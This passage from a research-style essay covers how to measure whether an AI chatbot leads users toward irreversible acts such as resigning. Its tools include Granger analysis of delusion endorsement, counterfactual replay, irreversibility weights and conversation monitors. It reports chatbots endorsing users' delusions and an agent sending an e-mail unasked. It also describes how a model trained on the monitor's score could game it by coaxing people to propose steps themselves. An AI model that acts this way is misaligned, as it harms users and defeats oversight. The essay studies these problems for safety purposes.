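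The accumulated averages reverse that order, probably because the chatbots produced many more messages endorsing delusions (28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% of users' messages). The confidence intervals for the accumulated averages overlap, so the data don't show which party influenced the other more overall.

By contrast, the chatbot's influence on itself clearly dominates. It at least doubled the odds of delusion in more than 39% of chatbot messages, and multiplied them by more than seven in about a quarter. It also tended to stay high once it had risen. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the user stops pushing. If commitments work the same way, an AI that has offered a resignation letter may keep treating resignation as the plan, even if the person doesn't mention it again.

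### How the rival view could survive

Mehta and colleagues describe temporal dependence as necessary but not sufficient for causal influence. Labelling errors are one reason for caution. When the labelling model flagged a user message as delusional, the human majority agreed only 67% of the time, and the model missed a fifth of the messages that the majority had flagged. The user's labelled past is therefore a noisy record of what the user believed. If a chatbot only echoes its user and has no effect on them, its messages are a second noisy record of the same beliefs, and the two records together predict the user's later delusions better than the user's record alone. The chatbot would then Granger-cause those delusions without having influenced them.

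The labelling model also received the three previous messages with each message it labelled. This context helps it interpret a reply like "yes, exactly", but could strengthen the apparent link between neighbouring messages from different speakers. Similarly, a long-lasting cause that nobody recorded, such as a manic episode or a story the user had asked the chatbot to keep up, could be mistaken for the influence of a speaker's earlier messages on their later ones.

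The sample is narrow too. Many of the 19 people came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the estimates describe conversations that had already gone badly. Ten of the 19 mostly used GPT-4o, and the model is unknown for another eight. With only 19 people, the estimates of how much individuals differ are rough. An experiment that led people into delusions would be unethical, so nobody has varied the chatbot's behaviour to measure its effect on users.

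The outcome is also a belief expressed in a message, whereas escalation concerns acts. In principle, a researcher could replace "endorses a delusion" with "takes a commitment step" and treat the AI's proposals as the impulses. But such a model would need many conversations, because the resignation conversation contains only four commitment steps, whereas users endorsed delusions 27,677 times in these logs. It would also have to include replies that slow the person down. Mehta and colleagues note that their study leaves out the effect of refusals and corrections.

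### Influence measured in the words

Another method applies Granger's idea to text and needs no labels. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, have a language model predict one speaker's words twice, once with the other speaker's earlier messages included and once with them masked. The gain in predictability from including those messages, measured in bits per token (a token is a word or part of one), is the "semantic transfer entropy" from the other speaker to the one whose words are predicted.

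In 300 conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, transfer from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction. Goodall and colleagues also examined 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that draws out the client's own reasons for change. Transfer from therapist to client was about twice as high in low-quality sessions (1.62) as in high-quality sessions (0.76), although only 23 sessions were of low quality. The measure therefore distinguishes to some extent between a therapist who steers and one who follows.

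Transfer can miss escalation. It was lower where persuaders used the foot-in-the-door technique. Goodall and colleagues suggest that some persuasive messages, such as personal stories, are self-contained and so don't help to predict the reply, though this doesn't make them less persuasive. Transfer can also be high when a person answers an AI's questions about their week without committing to anything, and low when they reply "OK, sent" after sending a message that loses them their job.

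### Rerunning one reply

A researcher who can run the AI again can use a more direct method called counterfactual replay. The researcher takes a real conversation up to a chosen message from the person, then has the same model and other models each write the next reply many times. The researcher then compares how large a step each reply proposes.

In version A, a good place to start is the moment when the list of grievances is finished. In an invented example, the original model writes 100 replies from that point. Sixty offer a resignation letter, which is one level up from the list, five propose resigning at once, which is three levels up, and 35 propose no step. The average is 0.75 levels. Another model offers the letter in 20 replies and proposes nothing in the other 80, for an average of 0.20. Given the same person and the same words, the original model escalates by 0.55 levels more on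 average. The 100 replies also show whether the reply the person received was typical of the model. If only two of them had offered a letter, the offer the person received would have been unusual for the model.

A single rerun would show very little, because two runs of the same scenario often differ. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, compared pairs of such runs. An AI auditor judged that the assistant behaved differently in 38% of the pairs. In another 35%, the conversation took a different path, but the assistant's behaviour was the same in the respects that counted.

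If every model offers to write the letter, the person's message may have called for one, or the models may all have learned to close with an offer. To tell which, the researcher needs a comparison from outside the usual range of chatbots, such as careers advisers answering the same message or a model instructed to help only with what the person asked.

Replay can also estimate the person's influence on the AI. The researcher rewords the person's message, keeps everything before it the same, and sees how the AI's proposals change. For the resignation conversation, a researcher might replace "So what now?" with "I'm not sure about this" and count how many replies still propose a step. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect a change. People in the study played Connect Four or Othello with an assistant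 that always had the best next move available and could either explain the position or give the move. The kind of help they got was related to how they talked to the assistant, though the study didn't vary their wording experimentally.

OpenAI already reruns single replies on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply, to forecast how often that model would misbehave. In the 13 cases where the frequency of disallowed content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change 12 times, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay set-up and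 the real product, such as in the tools available to the model, so anyone who replays a conversation without the original memory and settings risks similar errors.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. This result probably doesn't carry over to escalation, because most of the misbehaviour they tracked, such as lying about using a tool, is visible to a grader in one reply.

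Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared 15 models from four companies on the same 10,000 WildChat prompts. However, about two thirds of the conversations in their larger sample had at most two user messages, which leaves little room for step-by-step escalation.

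### Which turn to rerun

Rerunning every reply in a long history takes a lot of compute, and many of the replies don't matter. *Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) presents a way to find the ones that do, using text conversations between counsellors and people in crisis. For each of the counsellor's turns, a language model wrote ten likely replies. Another model estimated, for each reply, the probability that the person in crisis would eventually abandon the conversation. A moment counted as pivotal if the ten estimates varied widely.

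Counsellors took about 102 seconds to answer at the most pivotal moments and about 95 seconds at the least pivotal ones, so they seem to have sensed some of the difference. Pivotal moments were more common when people were unsure how to proceed, asked for advice or disclosed something significant. A chatbot's suggestion might also be influential at these moments. To adapt the method, a researcher would forecast the irreversible act instead of abandonment, and would need many conversations with known endings to train the model. Nguyen and colleagues' model was right 73% of the time.

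A signal that takes less work to measure is the turn at which an AI departs from what another model would have said. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, gave a test model and a reference model the same history and measured how much their probabilities for the next words differed at each turn. The gap levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it. This is some evidence against the assumption that models keep drifting further from the goal, but the conversations were short tasks, and the measure doesn't distinguish a change of tone from a change of advice.

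The choice of turn also determines how much of the AI's earlier behaviour is part of the fixed text. Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. In a broader set of conversations where Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 changed course only 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%, although some may have needed no correction. Anthropic explains that a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. This agrees with Mehta and colleagues' finding, reached by a different method, that chatbots influence themselves.

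A rerun that starts just before the letter is sent tests whether a model can recover from three earlier steps. To measure the AI's contribution to the whole series, the researcher also needs a rerun that starts before the AI's first proposal. If a fresh model rarely offers the letter at the beginning but usually proposes sending it at the end, the earlier messages created much of the pressure to send it.

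Another method removes one earlier reply and keeps the rest. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this Turn Surgery. The researchers replaced a single AI message with the word "Acknowledged", sent the recorded user messages again, and had the model generate new versions of its later replies. They chose 237 conversations with a simulated user, on tasks such as coding and mathematics, in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one such removal improved the final answer. Most individual removals changed nothing, and about one in nine made the answer worse.

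Some of that improvement could have come from just running the model again. Li and colleagues reran 40 conversations with and without the edit, and the edited versions still did better on average. A study of escalation would need the same control. In version A, the researcher could blank out the offer of a letter that the person "doesn't have to send" and count how often the AI still suggests telling a colleague.

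### Why the person's later messages can't be reused

In that last example, the person's next recorded message accepts the letter, which makes no sense if the AI has just said "Acknowledged". If the replay keeps that message anyway, it puts the letter back into the conversation, and the AI may carry on as if it had made the offer. The replay therefore misses the influence the AI has by changing what the person says, which is the part that matters most for escalation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their effects hold only for the recorded user messages and leave out how users might adapt.

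The researcher can avoid the problem by stopping after one new reply, but this measures only what the AI proposes. Continuing the conversation requires someone or something to answer in the person's place. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built a simulated user from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. It extracts what the programmer wanted, what would have satisfied them, and what prompted each request, then reacts to what the new agent does. If the original programmer objected to a premature change, the simulated user objects only if the new agent makes the same mistake.

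Across 89 sessions, the replies from Kim and colleagues' simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, and 44.9 when it had to write three in a row. The closest competitor followed a script of the programmer's recorded messages. In 96% of its replays, that simulator passively accepted the agent's work or told it to continue at least once, mostly because no scripted message fitted. In a study of escalation, a simulated person like that would take every step on offer and make almost any AI look like the leader. Kim and colleagues' simulator erred in the opposite direction. In about half of its replays, it asked for extra work that the real programmer never requested, which would make the person look like the leader.

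Even a simulator that imitated people well (a separate problem) could start with wishes that the person formed only during the recorded conversation. A programmer usually knows at the start that a bug needs fixing, but in version A the person wants to resign only by the end. A model of their wishes drawn from the full transcript would include resigning, so the simulated person would bring up the letter even with an AI that never mentioned it. The replay would then make the AI's idea look like the person's own. One remedy is to build the simulated person only from what they said before the AI's first proposal, though in version A that leaves only complaints about work.

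## Weighting steps by how hard they are to undo

Version B came out as a tie because every commitment step counted as one, so a private list of grievances weighed as much as a letter of resignation. Equal counting would also be misleading for a longer version A. If the person had proposed six more small steps, such as looking up the notice period or choosing a leaving date, the AI-led share would fall from 3/4 to 3/10, although the AI would still have proposed resigning.

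Irreversibility weights are meant to correct for this. Economists have explained why steps that can't be undone deserve extra caution, and computer scientists have tried to measure irreversibility, though in environments much simpler than an office.

### Why an irreversible choice should clear a higher bar

The economic argument goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the argument with a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. The owner knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not what the forest is worth. They can preserve the forest this year and still clear it next year, but they can't undo clearing it. If next year will bring better information, preserving the forest for now has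 an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait and see what its product will sell for, and should count that lost option as part of the factory's cost. Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two kinds of option value are formally equivalent.

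The same calculation works for a job. Suppose that staying is worth 0 to the person, and that resigning is equally likely to turn out well (+20) or badly (−15). Resigning now has an expected value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-15) = 2.5$$

That is better than staying, so someone who considers only those two options should resign. Now suppose that waiting a month costs 2, in stress for example, and reveals which outcome the person would get. They can then resign if the news is good and stay if it is bad:

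$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) - 2 = 8$$

Waiting is worth 8, or 5.5 more than resigning now. Before subtracting the cost of the month, the information is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. In Fisher's notation, this is

$$E[\max(X, 0)] - \max(E[X], 0)$$

where $X$ is the result of resigning and $E$ is an average over the possible outcomes. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns something useless can ignore it. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the matching rule for investors, which is to commit only when putting the project off costs more than the expected value of the information. For the person in the example, the month would have to cost more than 7.5.

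The option to wait also raises the confidence a person needs before resigning. Let $p$ be the probability that resigning turns out well. If the only choice is between resigning and staying, the person should resign when $20p - 15(1-p)$ is above zero, which requires $p$ to be at least 43%. If they can wait, resigning now also has to beat the expected value of waiting, $20p - 2$, which requires $p$ to be at least 87%.

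All this depends on the person learning something during the month. If they learn nothing, waiting is worth only 0.5. If what they learn points the right way three times out of four, waiting is worth about 3.6, still more than 2.5. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided. News about a reorganisation at work arrives this way, but a person may have to leave the job to find out whether they would miss it. An AI that suggests waiting should therefore also suggest what to find out in the meantime, such as whether the manager would agree to a transfer.

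Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early because they underweight what a commitment rules out. The resignation example suggests a narrower diagnosis, that the mistake comes from comparing only "resign" and "stay". The 8 is itself an expected value, and a system that maximised expected value would wait if waiting were among its options. In version A, the AI never mentions waiting, so the person doesn't get to compare it with the other two options.

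### Measuring what an action rules out

The calculation assumes that resigning is irreversible. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, have tried to get agents to identify irreversible actions on their own.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to complete a task without doing needless damage on the way. A simple method is to penalise an agent when it can no longer get back to where it was. But the penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over every state the world could be in:

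$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s';s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states, $s_t$ is the current state and $s'$ is the baseline state. $R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). If a person could reach all ten possible situations before resigning and only six afterwards, $d$ would be 0.4. In one test, an agent had to move a box that was blocking its path. The simple penalty didn't stop it from pushing the box irreversibly into a corner, but relative reachability did.

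The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, another agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. They recommend comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

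Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The agent's reward is reduced by this penalty, scaled and multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how cautious the agent should be. Five extra goals, even random ones, were enough to prevent side effects in the test worlds. Turner and colleagues suggest this is because goals tend to depend on the same things. For example, a broken machine makes it harder for a factory to produce almost anything.

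*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) describes a way to learn irreversibility from experience alone. It trains a model to predict which of two events in an agent's history came first. If a vase is always whole first and broken later, something irreversible probably happened in between.

The usual order of steps doesn't always show how hard they are to undo, though. People nearly always complain about a job before they resign from it, but complaining isn't irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method applies one threshold to every situation and looks only a fixed time ahead, so it can miss a return that takes longer. It would not distinguish someone who returns to an old employer after three years from someone who never could.

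### Why none of these gives a weight for resigning

Relative reachability requires a list of every possible state, which nobody could make for a person's life. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld, a small board of squares. Many states of a person's life also depend partly on what other people think, such as whether a colleague still sees the person as someone who might leave. Learning from the order of events requires many runs through the same world, but a person usually resigns from a particular job only once.

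The agents in these experiments also push the box themselves, whereas in the resignation conversation the AI only writes text and the person acts on it. A penalty on the AI's direct effects would therefore be close to zero in both versions. Including the person's actions in the penalty would require a model of how the AI's words influenced those actions.

Attainable utility preservation comes closest to a method a human rater could use. The rater could list goals the person might come to have, such as a promotion, a move to another city or a mortgage, and estimate how much harder each would be to reach after the step. But Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for making goals easier to reach as well as harder, partly so that it has no incentive to resist being switched off. For a person, only the steps that make goals harder to reach should count, because people don't need protection from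 a step that opens up a better career.

A rater can also compare a step against a baseline. If the person told a colleague, the baseline should be how the same evening would have gone if they hadn't, rather than their life before they opened the chat.

### The weighted AI-led share

The weights below are illustrative judgements. The person can delete the list and the draft, although they can't forget having written them. They can't take back what they told the colleague, but they can say they have changed their mind. The employer may refuse to let them withdraw the letter, and even a similar job elsewhere would not restore everything they lost.

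| Step | Weight | Initiator in version A | Initiator in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private list | 0.05 | Person | AI |
| Draft letter | 0.05 | AI | AI |
| Telling a colleague | 0.4 | AI | Person |
| Sending the letter | 0.9 | AI | Person |

The weighted share is the weight of the steps the AI initiated divided by the total weight of all steps, 1.4. In version A it is (0.05 + 0.4 + 0.9)/1.4, or 96%. In version B it is (0.05 + 0.05)/1.4, or 7%. Weighting widens the gap between the versions from 25 percentage points under equal counting to 89, which fits the common view that the person in version B made their own decision.

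A share doesn't measure how much was at stake. An AI would score 100% if it proposed only the list and the draft and the conversation stopped there. An observer should therefore also report the total weight of the AI's steps, which is 1.35 in version A and 0.10 in version B. The alarm threshold for either number is a separate decision.

Both results hold even when the weights change a lot. If the employer is known to let people withdraw a resignation, a rater might lower the last weight from 0.9 to 0.2. Version A would then score 93% and version B 14%. For version B to reach 50%, the combined weight of telling the colleague and sending the letter would have to be only 0.10.

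In other conversations, the result depends more on the choice of weights. If the person rather than the AI had proposed sending the letter in version A, the AI-led share would be 32%. But in an office where gossip travels fast and the manager is forgiving, telling a colleague might deserve a weight of 0.8 and sending the letter 0.5. The share would then be 61%, and the same conversation would count as AI-led.

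Weighting also makes mistakes about who initiated a step affect the result more. Sending the letter carries 64% of the total weight, compared with 25% under equal counting, so whoever is labeled as its initiator gets most of the total. If a coder treated the AI's offer to draft a letter in version B as a proposal to send one, the AI's share in that version would rise from 7% to 71%. It makes sense to have several people check the label on the heaviest step and spend less time on the others.

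More basically, the weights cover only what each step closes off by itself. The AI in version B gets almost no credit for the draft, although the person might not have resigned without it. Krakovna and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still whole a moment later, so they also look at what will happen if the agent does nothing more. A rater could similarly add the later losses that a step makes more likely. If drafting the letter raised the chance of sending it from 10% to 30%, that would add 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the draft's weight. Version B would rise to 18%. But once the person sends the letter, this counts part of that loss twice, so the adjustment suits a conversation still in progress better than a final tally. It also requires an estimate of influence, which is much harder to get than a label.

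### Who should set the weights

Using a published ranking of harms would avoid the need to judge every case afresh, but the available one misses important differences between cases. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks eleven kinds of harm by how irreversible they are. It puts harm to reputation or identity fifth and financial or occupational harm last, because compensation, a new job, insurance or welfare can make up for most financial or occupational harm. On that ranking, telling a colleague could deserve more weight than resigning. The paper gives brief reasons for its order but no data on how often people recover, and its broad categories can't distinguish a nurse with six job offers from a 60-year-old in a town with one employer.

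The developer could set the weights, but it would benefit from low ones because they make its product look less influential. The person knows their own savings and prospects better than anyone, but someone caught up in version A may say "I can always find something else" because the conversation has made them feel that way. Their answer is more reliable if the AI asks about savings and notice periods before it proposes anything.

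As a workable compromise, people outside the company could publish a range of weights for each common type of step, using data such as how long people take to find work again. Facts about the person would then narrow the range. If a conversation counts as AI-led at one end of the range but not at the other, an observer should report that it is unclear whether the AI led.

Better data would not end the disagreement, because people also differ on how much reversibility matters morally. Khan and Prithula compare eleven ethical theories. Reversibility is highly important in utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. It is secondary in theories based on duties or rights, since a wrong remains a wrong even if someone repairs the damage. If the AI had lied to get the list written, a weight of 0.05 would be a poor measure of how seriously it had wronged the person.

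### Twenty students and an e-mail

A small study suggests that users care about more than the size of the possible loss. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send messages, edit files and run commands. Each student completed five tasks, in which the agent found a payment deadline, wrote and sent an e-mail to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales.

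| Task | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a deadline | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Sending an e-mail | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internships | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The e-mail stood out, although the assignment had higher stakes. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the message without asking. One admitted telling it to send the e-mail once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, regret that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even if it did the job well. They suggest that the students reacted this way less because of the stakes than because the e-mail was both irreversible and visible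 to other people.

The study can't separate those two causes from each other or from several others. The researchers classed both the e-mail and the assignment check as irreversible, but the agent only checked the assignment without submitting it, so the comparison may mainly show that people object more when an agent acts than when it advises. The students also rated the e-mail as less successful than the other tasks (3.70, against at least 4.30), which could explain some of the lower trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order and used the same agent, which offered no preview before sending. The e-mail went to a test account, and the students might have reacted more strongly if it had gone to a real recipient.

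Even so, the result is a reason to record how visible a step is as well as how hard it is to undo. A secret step can be as hard to undo as a public announcement, but other people start to act on the announcement. In the resignation conversation, telling the colleague would then matter more. The student who had asked for the e-mail to be sent also shows that someone can initiate a step and still want a final check. The AI in version B led almost none of the weighted steps, but it could still have asked, "Are you sure you want to send this tonight?"

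### Laws that make a step reversible

Lawmakers can make a step easier to undo instead of measuring how irreversible it is. Consumers in the European Union who buy something online or on the doorstep can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. American workers aged 40 or over who sign away age discrimination claims, often in return for severance pay, generally have seven days to revoke the agreement.

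Most places have no equivalent for ordinary resignations. In Britain, an employee usually needs the employer's consent to withdraw a resignation, although tribunals make some allowance for words spoken in the heat of the moment.

In the earlier example, suppose the person had such a right and could take back the resignation within a month, losing 3 to embarrassment and paperwork. Resigning now would then be worth ½(20) − ½(3) = 8.5, slightly more than the 8 from waiting. If a resignation is easy enough to undo, waiting is no longer the better choice.

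However, the right has to last long enough for the person to learn something new, and fourteen days is little use if that information takes a month to arrive. Even when the right lasts long enough, people may not use it, because someone who has announced a decision has reasons to defend it, as Staw's business students did.

An assistant with access to the person's e-mail could offer an informal cooling-off period by writing the letter in the evening, scheduling it for the following afternoon and explaining how to cancel it. The person would still get the letter they asked for, and the step would get a much lower weight until the afternoon because they could still undo it.

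### When waiting is the irreversible choice

For some people, waiting a month can do more lasting damage than acting. A tumour may spread while a patient looks for a third opinion, and someone who stays with a violent partner may be badly hurt. The OECD describes the same trade-off in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that happens while governments wait may also be irreversible.

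The economic argument can account for this if the calculation includes the possible losses from waiting. Suppose the month in the resignation example also carried a 10% chance of a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting would rise from 2 to 12, and waiting would be worth −2, compared with 2.5 for acting now. An AI that recommended patience because leaving is "a big step" would then be giving bad advice. But acting quickly isn't always safer. Leaving a violent partner can increase the danger for a time, so a plan made with a specialist service may be better than either a hasty exit or an open-ended delay.

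The weighted share handles cases badly when waiting closes off options. If an AI persuades someone to give a violent partner another month, the person may not have done anything that binds them more than before, so a coder would record no commitment step. The AI's share would stay at zero while the person's options shrank. One fix is to record every proposal to wait and weight it by what the delay could close off.

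Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar fault in their own baseline. If a robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means crashing. Spilling coffee in the car hardly matters compared with a crash, so the robot gets no penalty for it. A rater who assumes that the person's life will stay as it is makes the opposite mistake, because the job or the relationship may already be getting worse.

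### Would heavy weights make assistants favour the status quo?

A developer who penalised an AI for every irreversible step might end up with one that never helps anyone leave anything. Turner and colleagues' agents, for example, never reached their goal when $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching it ended the episode and made all the extra goals unattainable, and the penalty for that was larger than the reward. Resigning similarly closes off many things a person could still do in their old job, so a sufficiently cautious assistant would treat every resignation as a mistake.

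Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which can't be made without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette has to be able to outweigh the penalty for the eggs. An assistant that helps with a resignation needs to know how much the person wants to leave, which only the person can tell it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the penalty as the system runs, to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes within a limit. That would be better than a fixed guess. But if the system counted only regretted resignations as bad outcomes, and not the years people spent in jobs they should have left, it would still become too cautious.

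The weighted share is less vulnerable to this objection than a penalty on irreversible steps, because it doesn't count help with a step the person proposed against the AI. In version B, the AI scores only 7% even though the person resigns.

Training a model to lower its share would be riskier. The model could learn to stop proposing irreversible steps when one is clearly needed, such as going to hospital tonight. It could also learn to get the person to propose the step first, by asking "What do you think the next step is?" until they answer "Send it." A developer could test for the first problem by checking how often the model recommends urgent action to people who need it, but the second would look like an improvement in every number based on the share.

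## Monitoring a whole conversation as it unfolds

The weighted AI-led share is calculated after a conversation ends, and by then the person in version A has resigned. A trajectory-level monitor keeps a similar score during the conversation. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues for judging whole dialogues in mental health, where most safety tests grade a chatbot's final reply after one or a few turns. The harmful spirals that worry clinicians often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. On this view, testing only the end point detects harm only once it is advanced. Morrin wants evaluators to record when a warning sign first appears, how it builds up, and whether the chatbot's safety responses last.

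### What a monitor reads and remembers

To detect AI-led escalation, a monitor needs the messages from both sides and, if possible, the AI's next reply before the person sees it. It has to record what the person originally wanted, which acts have come up and who raised each one, which steps the person has taken, and what they have refused. It then outputs a running total and, if the total passes a threshold, an alarm with the messages that triggered it, so that someone can check them.

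The person's original aim affects what counts as escalation by the AI. If they open with "help me resign by Friday", the AI's offer to draft the letter should add nothing to the escalation total.

The simplest design has a judge model reread the whole transcript after every reply, so it can find a proposal made an hour earlier or notice that the person asked for direction. But rereading takes a lot of computation. If a conversation has 100 exchanges of 300 tokens each, reading it once takes 30,000 tokens, and rereading it after every exchange takes about 1.5 million. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) avoided this by scoring each exchange separately. The average of those scores closely tracked the scores for full conversations, but separate scores can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of a later one, which a monitor needs to know to tell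 who initiated a step.

A monitor that uses less compute reads each message once and updates a score. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes one built to detect users who try to draw forbidden content out of a model bit by bit. It tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. To detect AI-led escalation, the last signal would have to measure whether the person, rather than the model, is refusing less often.

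A fixed blend of the three signals reached an AUROC of about 0.60, while a judge model that read the full transcript scored close to 1.0 on the same artificial conversations. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad conversation above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A small trained model did much better than the fixed blend, scoring 0.919 on attacks written by people. Mishra and colleagues also found that in one existing test set every gradual attack had three user messages and every direct attack, the comparison group, had only one, so counting messages separated the two perfectly. Escalating conversations are probably longer than average too, so anyone testing a monitor for them needs harmless conversations of the same length.

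### A running total for the resignation

Suppose a monitor adds up the irreversibility weights of the steps the AI initiated and raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.4, about the weight of telling a colleague.

| Step | Weight | AI-led total in version A | AI-led total in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private list | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Draft letter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Telling a colleague | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
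| Sending the letter | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.10 |

Version A sets off the alarm at the third step, and version B never does. Any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.45 gives the same result. Version B's low total means only that the AI didn't lead the person to the last step, which may still be unsafe.

A sum works better than an average for this purpose. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which deals with attacks on models, points out that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it, however many suspicious messages there are. But a plain sum grows with the length of the conversation, so thirty trivial suggestions scored at 0.02 each would add up to 0.6 and raise the alarm in a harmless conversation about tidying a desk.

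The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, deals with this. E. S. Page devised it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a process has shifted slightly. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply it to conversations in this form:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the evidence at turn $t$ (in that system, the log-odds that the conversation is an attack), and $k$ is the average of $x_t$ in ordinary conversations. The score stays near zero while the evidence is ordinary and climbs when the evidence is repeatedly above average. In the resignation example, the weights serve as evidence, the AI replies once per step, and $k = 0.02$ per reply. Version A's score goes 0, 0.03, 0.41, 1.29 and still raises the alarm at the third step. Version B's score peaks at 0.06, and the score for the thirty trivial suggestions stays at zero.

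The test's drawback for commitments is that its score falls as the conversation moves on. After version A reaches 0.41, twenty replies about holiday plans would bring the score down to 0.01, although the colleague still knows. That decline suits a factory, where yesterday's readings are of little use in judging today's machine. For steps that can't be undone, it seems better to keep the plain total and use CUSUM for evidence that loses relevance over time, such as a pushy tone. A monitor could also have a judge model reread the transcript only when either score gets close to its threshold, which would save most of the computation.

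### Why the proposal has to be scored first

If the monitor adds a step's weight only after the person has taken that step, the alarm in version A comes when the colleague already knows. With a threshold of 0.5, it would come after the letter had been sent.

Yan and colleagues measure this kind of delay as *detection lead*, the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. Their system raised the alarm a little over one turn ahead on three sets of attacks, while filters that judged each turn separately were late on average. With commitments, the harm comes when the person acts, after the AI's reply, so the monitor has a little more time. It can add the weight of the proposal in the AI's drafted reply to the weight of the AI-led steps already taken. When the AI drafts a suggestion to tell a colleague, the total is 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, which triggers the alarm before the suggestion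 is sent.

If the person turns down a proposal, the monitor should subtract its weight from the total, because they haven't committed to anything new. But it should keep a record of the refusal so that it can detect when the AI keeps proposing the same step.

### GAUGE and the emotional direction of a reply

Some monitors use data from inside the model instead of its text. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) designed GAUGE, described in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, to detect replies that push a child's conversation towards distress without using toxic language. At each point in a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. GAUGE averages those probabilities over the reply for a list of emotion words, which gives a profile of the emotions the model was close to expressing.

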